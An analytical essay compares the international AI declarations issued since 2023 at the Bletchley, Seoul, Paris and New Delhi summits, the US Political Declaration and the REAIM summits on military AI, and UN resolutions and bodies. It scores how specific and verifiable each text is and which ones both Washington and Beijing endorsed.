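Governments that struggle to write a text together will sometimes both sign one that a third country has drafted. Since 2023, four AI summits have each produced a broad declaration, and groups of governments have issued four more on military AI. The United States endorsed six of the eight and China endorsed four. The three that both endorsed came from Bletchley and The Hague in 2023 and New Delhi in 2026. None of the three gives either government a specific duty. The closest thing to one is the Bletchley governments' statement that they looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

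Most of these declarations are several pages long, so the quickest way to find what the signatories themselves will do is to search for the verbs that compliance coders look for.

### Four AI summits

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, two weeks before Biden and Xi met at Woodside. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union. These governments accepted that the most capable AI systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They used their strongest verb, "resolve", four times, each for something a government could do by sending people to conferences: working together on safe AI, broadening their cooperation, supporting a network of scientific research and keeping up a global dialogue.

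On the second day, a smaller group discussed the testing of new models. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, including the United States but not China, along with the European Union and ten AI companies and units. China did not necessarily refuse to join, since Britain may not have invited it to that session. Whatever the reason, China took part only in the general text, not in the more practical one on testing.

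The most useful result of the Bletchley summit was a review of the scientific evidence on AI risks, backed by the governments there and led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated experts to advise on the first full edition. The Bletchley Declaration promised support for research in general but did not mention a report, so an analyst who scored only the declaration would have missed it. But the International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, so neither the United States nor China had to change anything in response.

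South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union backed its *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The United States signed it, but China did not. The ministers wrote that they were "committed" to promoting AI education and easier access to AI resources. They were more cautious on safety, using "resolve" for future scientific reports and "plan" for sharing test data between their safety institutes, "as appropriate".

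Seoul produced one dated item, a plan by ministers to identify the level at which an AI model's risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* had a headline about nations setting red lines, but the article noted that the statement lacked specificity. The Paris declaration nine months later contained no such thresholds. Calling this a broken promise would be harsh, because the ministers had stated only an ambition.

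The ministers were more precise about their concerns, saying that a model's ability to copy and adapt itself without explicit human approval could pose a severe risk. Chinese and Western scientists had proposed forbidding similar behaviour when they met in Beijing two months earlier. If China had signed, the two governments would have had an agreed starting point in 2026 for deciding which incidents their channel should cover.

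Leaders of ten countries and the European Union also issued a separate text, which the UK government published as *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It led to the network of AI safety institutes whose teams later tested models together. Those joint tests are probably the most practical result of any of the summits, but China had no part in the statement that led to them.

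The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 reversed the pattern. China endorsed the statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and the United States and Britain did not. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64 signatories. The statement's strongest verb was "launched", used for a platform and incubator to support public-interest AI projects, and this required action only from the platform's founding members. The text set no deadline for any government. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), the notice confirming that member governments had approved the statement, is marked "NBI", for non-binding instrument. The member governments had finished voting on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, so the leaders were in effect announcing what officials had already settled.

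India's summit followed in February 2026. Both rivals endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with a list of 92 countries and organisations, including Russia and Iran. In about two pages, the signatories "take note" of initiatives six times and use the word "voluntary" ten times. Their strongest promise was that they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity. They named several new platforms, including a library of safety tools called the Trusted AI Commons, but no government promised to contribute to any of them. The declaration sets no deadlines, reporting duties or date for the next summit.

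### Military declarations

The firmest wording on military AI is in a declaration that the United States wrote. The State Department unveiled its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023. The first version included a promise to keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. The United States had already made this promise with Britain and France in 2022, but the clause was gone from the declaration by the time it began announcing endorsements in November 2023.

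Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, printed the revised text with a commentary. The declaration lists ten measures that states "should" take, such as senior oversight of the most consequential systems, rigorous testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A separate list sets out what the endorsing states "will" do, including implementing the measures and releasing "appropriate information" about how they have done so. This commitment to release information is closer to a reporting duty than anything in the other declarations in this group.

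The declaration's limits are plain from the commentary by Chris Jenks and Shawn Steene, who helped develop it at the Pentagon. They traced several measures to rules the American military already had, so much of the declaration was not new for Washington. They also explained that only a country's own defence personnel need to be able to audit its systems, so a rival would learn only what the other government considered appropriate to publish.

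Thirty-two states had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023. By the following March there were 54, and their delegates held a first meeting and planned three working groups, according to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a note by the American law firm Akin Gump. China was not among the 54 states, and the South China Morning Post called it "notably absent".

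The other three military texts come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in The Hague in February 2023. The first summit ended with a Call to Action. The South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported that the United States and China both signed it. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 signatory states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

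Most of the 25 paragraphs in REAIM (2023) begin with a verb such as "recognise", "invite" or "encourage". In one, the signatories go further and promise that they "will work to ensure" that people remain accountable for military decisions made with the help of AI. China and the United States both accepted that sentence, but it would still allow a program to choose a strike as long as a commander was accountable for it. The participants set no deadlines. The Dutch hosts announced a Global Commission to study military AI (Government of the Netherlands, 2023), which published its findings in September 2025.

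The nuclear clause reappeared at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024. The Blueprint for Action, in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), used almost the same words as the American text of February 2023. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that 61 states supported the Blueprint. The United States was among them, but China did not sign, as Fortune (2024) reported. Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted the narrower version, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. That timing suggests Beijing objected more to the breadth of the clause, or to the forum, than to the idea that people should make that decision. But the Blueprint has 20 points, so China may have had other reasons for staying out.

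The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, and neither rival endorsed its Pathways to Action. REAIM (2026) dropped the nuclear clause again but came closer to naming steps an outsider could look for. Under it, states should keep audit trails, set up ways to report incidents, and consider naming a national focal point, "for example, a Chief Responsible AI Officer". They should also consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

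The wording of these texts became weaker as their content became more detailed. In The Hague, the governments wrote "we will". All 20 points of the later Blueprint are things the signatories "invite all stakeholders" to do. Three of those points begin with "commit", so the signatories invited everyone, presumably including themselves, to commit to more discussion and training. The practical recommendations from A Coruña also follow an invitation. Under a strict reading, The Hague text could therefore count as a commitment, though it is the vaguest of the three, and the other two only as advice.

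### Did specific wording drive the rivals away?

The number of rivals that endorsed the outcome of the REAIM summits fell from two in The Hague to one in Seoul and none in A Coruña. Total signatures rose slightly from The Hague to Seoul, although the Seoul text was more specific, then fell in A Coruña. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, only 35 of the 85 countries present in A Coruña signed on the day, and some were uncomfortable even though the text was non-binding. The list of signatories in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later reached 45.

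(The same Reuters report said that China had stayed out of both earlier summits' texts. That is right for Seoul but wrong for The Hague, where Reuters itself had reported China's signature three years before.)

The best comparison is between two declarations from February 2026. The United States and China both declined to endorse the Pathways to Action on February 5, but both had endorsed the New Delhi declaration by February 21. Neither country's government changed in those 16 days, and relations between them did not change dramatically. The Pathways to Action called for incident reporting, while the New Delhi declaration took note of voluntary playbooks. This supports the idea that vague wording attracts rivals, though the Pathways to Action also dealt with armed forces, a subject governments guard more closely than development, which the New Delhi declaration addressed.

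Explanations other than vague wording fit some of the record better. The United States endorsed all five declarations under Biden but only one of three under Trump. The first it refused was the Paris declaration, even though the wording was vague. The Trump administration had been in office for three weeks, and Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. Britain also refused, and its reason contradicts the theory that vague wording wins endorsements, because a government spokesperson complained that the text was not practical enough.

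China's choices may have depended as much on who wrote a declaration as on what it said. At The Hague, Beijing recommended working through the United Nations, according to the South China Morning Post. China never joined the declaration that Washington drafted.

RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, considers further causes of the poor turnout in A Coruña. The summit lost momentum when its hosts postponed it from 2025, and the United States and Europe were quarrelling over Greenland. RSIS rejects the popular explanation that UN resolutions on military AI had drawn governments away from REAIM. The Netherlands and South Korea had sponsored those resolutions themselves, to bring the summits' ideas to more countries.

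Specific wording probably discouraged some governments from signing, especially the two with the most military AI to protect. Nobody can say how many it discouraged, because the hosts and the American administration changed at the same time as the wording.

### What both accepted at the United Nations

In 2024 the United States and China co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions in the UN General Assembly, which adopted both without a vote. The American resolution, adopted in March with more than 120 co-sponsors, was about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The Chinese resolution, adopted in July with more than 140 co-sponsors, was about helping developing countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure.

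Co-sponsoring a resolution is better evidence of consent than silence during a consensus decision, because a government has to ask for its name to go on the draft. Still, both resolutions required little of governments. The American resolution called on them to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law, but each government judges its own systems, and resolutions of this kind are only recommendations. Both texts also left out military uses.

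Two months after the first vote, the leaders in Seoul credited the American resolution with having "solidified the global understanding" of the need for safeguards (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Declarations on AI often praise earlier ones, which can make a small body of promises look larger.

The UN has also created two standing bodies, an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments agreed to establish them in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a set of political commitments on technology. The General Assembly settled the terms in August 2025, again without a vote. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must produce an annual report that does not prescribe policy. The Dialogue was to receive the panel's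 report and meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027.

American support had ended by September 2025, when Kratsios gave his speech against centralized control of AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favor and the United States against. By late 2026 the UN had a panel with named members and a yearly deadline, and a dialogue with fixed venues. Neither needs American consent, so both have continued, but they are no longer something the two rivals agree on.

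### The texts against the four tests

The table scores the most demanding promise in each text, and "new" means new for Washington or Beijing.

| Text | Strongest wording | New? | Agreed by both? | Specific? | Verifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "Resolve" to cooperate | Partly: both accepted that AI could cause catastrophic harm | Yes | Only about meeting again in 2024 | Only the meeting |
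| Seoul ministers, 2024 | "Plan" to share test data and identify risk thresholds | Yes | No, US only | Partly: proposals hoped for before Paris | Partly: anyone could see whether they published proposals |
| Paris, 2025 | "Launched" a platform | Partly | No, China only | Only for the platform's founders | The platform's existence |
| New Delhi, 2026 | "Will work to foster shared understanding" | No | Yes | No | No |
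| Political Declaration, 2023 | "Will" implement ten measures and release information | Little, for the US | No, US only | Partly | Hardly: each state decides what to release |
| The Hague, 2023 | "Will work to ensure" that people stay accountable | Little | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | Invitation to keep control of nuclear decisions | No, for the US | No, US only | Partly | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Invitation to keep audit trails and name focal points | Partly | No, neither | Partly | Focal points, yes. Audit trails, no |
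| US-led UN resolution, 2024 | Call to stop uses that violate human rights | Little | Yes | No | No |
| China-led UN resolution, 2024 | Encouragement to help developing countries | Little | Yes | No | No |
| UN panel and Dialogue, 2025 | A yearly report and meeting | Yes | At first, until Washington objected | Yes, but the duties fall on the UN | Yes |

Five of the eleven have a clear "yes" for agreement by both, and none of those five is specific about anything except a meeting.

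### What commentators made of the same texts

Few analysts have scored these declarations systematically. The closest attempt is the RSIS commentary on A Coruña, which compared the Pathways to Action with the Global Commission's five core recommendations. Governments had taken up two, on anchoring military AI in law and ethics and on national policies that guarantee human responsibility. They had left out the three that would have created a legal duty or a standing body: a legally binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS found the omissions unsurprising, because nuclear powers do not want conditions on their arsenals and new institutions cost money.

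Commentators disagree more about the Political Declaration. Gizmodo criticized it in *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* (2023), while Lauren Kahn of CSET called it "incredibly significant" in CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* and thought it could lead to binding rules. Gizmodo was writing about the February version, which had a nuclear clause and no signatories besides the United States. Kahn was writing about the November version, which had dozens of signatories and no nuclear clause. Gizmodo also wanted an enforceable rule, whereas Kahn expected "common sense agreements that everyone would agree to" and saw their wide appeal as a strength, though a bargaining theorist would worry about that appeal.

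The organisers were more impressed by the REAIM texts than outside readers were. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in NDTV's *South Korea Summit Announces 'Blueprint' For Using AI In The Military* that the Blueprint was moving governments "more towards action". RSIS (2025) agreed that the Blueprint improved on the Call to Action, which it considered very broad.

Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in New Delhi, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described a week with a lot of investment but few binding promises.

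### Are shared words and standing bodies worth the vagueness?

Drafters of these declarations seem to have used loose wording to win wide support at least once. The State Department cut the nuclear clause, the most demanding sentence in its own declaration, before asking others to join. CNAS (2024) regretted the cut and urged Washington to seek agreement on the nuclear norms again, but still regarded the shortened declaration as the outline of a growing consensus.

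Defenders reply that governments develop a common vocabulary before they agree on common rules. RSIS (2025) argued that a binding agreement on military AI may never arrive, so restraint could depend on whether summits like REAIM can entrench norms. The nuclear clause gives this some support. It passed from the three allies' paper to the American draft and the Seoul Blueprint, and a shorter form of it later appeared in Lima. By then, officials in Beijing had seen the phrase in several documents, which may have made a version of it easier to accept. But China had endorsed none of those documents, and it accepted the principle in a meeting with the American president. This suggests that direct bargaining secured China's consent to wording that came from the declarations.

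The case for standing bodies is stronger, because they keep producing work after the signatories lose interest. The International AI Safety Report has continued through changes of government in both Britain and the United States. The UN panel must report every year, even if the US government objects. Such work could help American and Chinese negotiators agree on what an AI incident is, even if it never obliges either government to report one. A declaration that creates a body with members, money and a deadline has therefore achieved more than one that restates principles, but creating such a body does not amount to restraint by either rival.

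The defenders' argument also weakens with repetition. By 2026 even RSIS thought a fourth REAIM summit might need to shift from outcome documents to putting limits into practice. The A Coruña summit ended without a date or host for another meeting. The summit's advice to name a national focal point would be an easy place to start. Washington and Beijing could each publish a name now without endorsing anything, and the incident channel needs an office at each end anyway.
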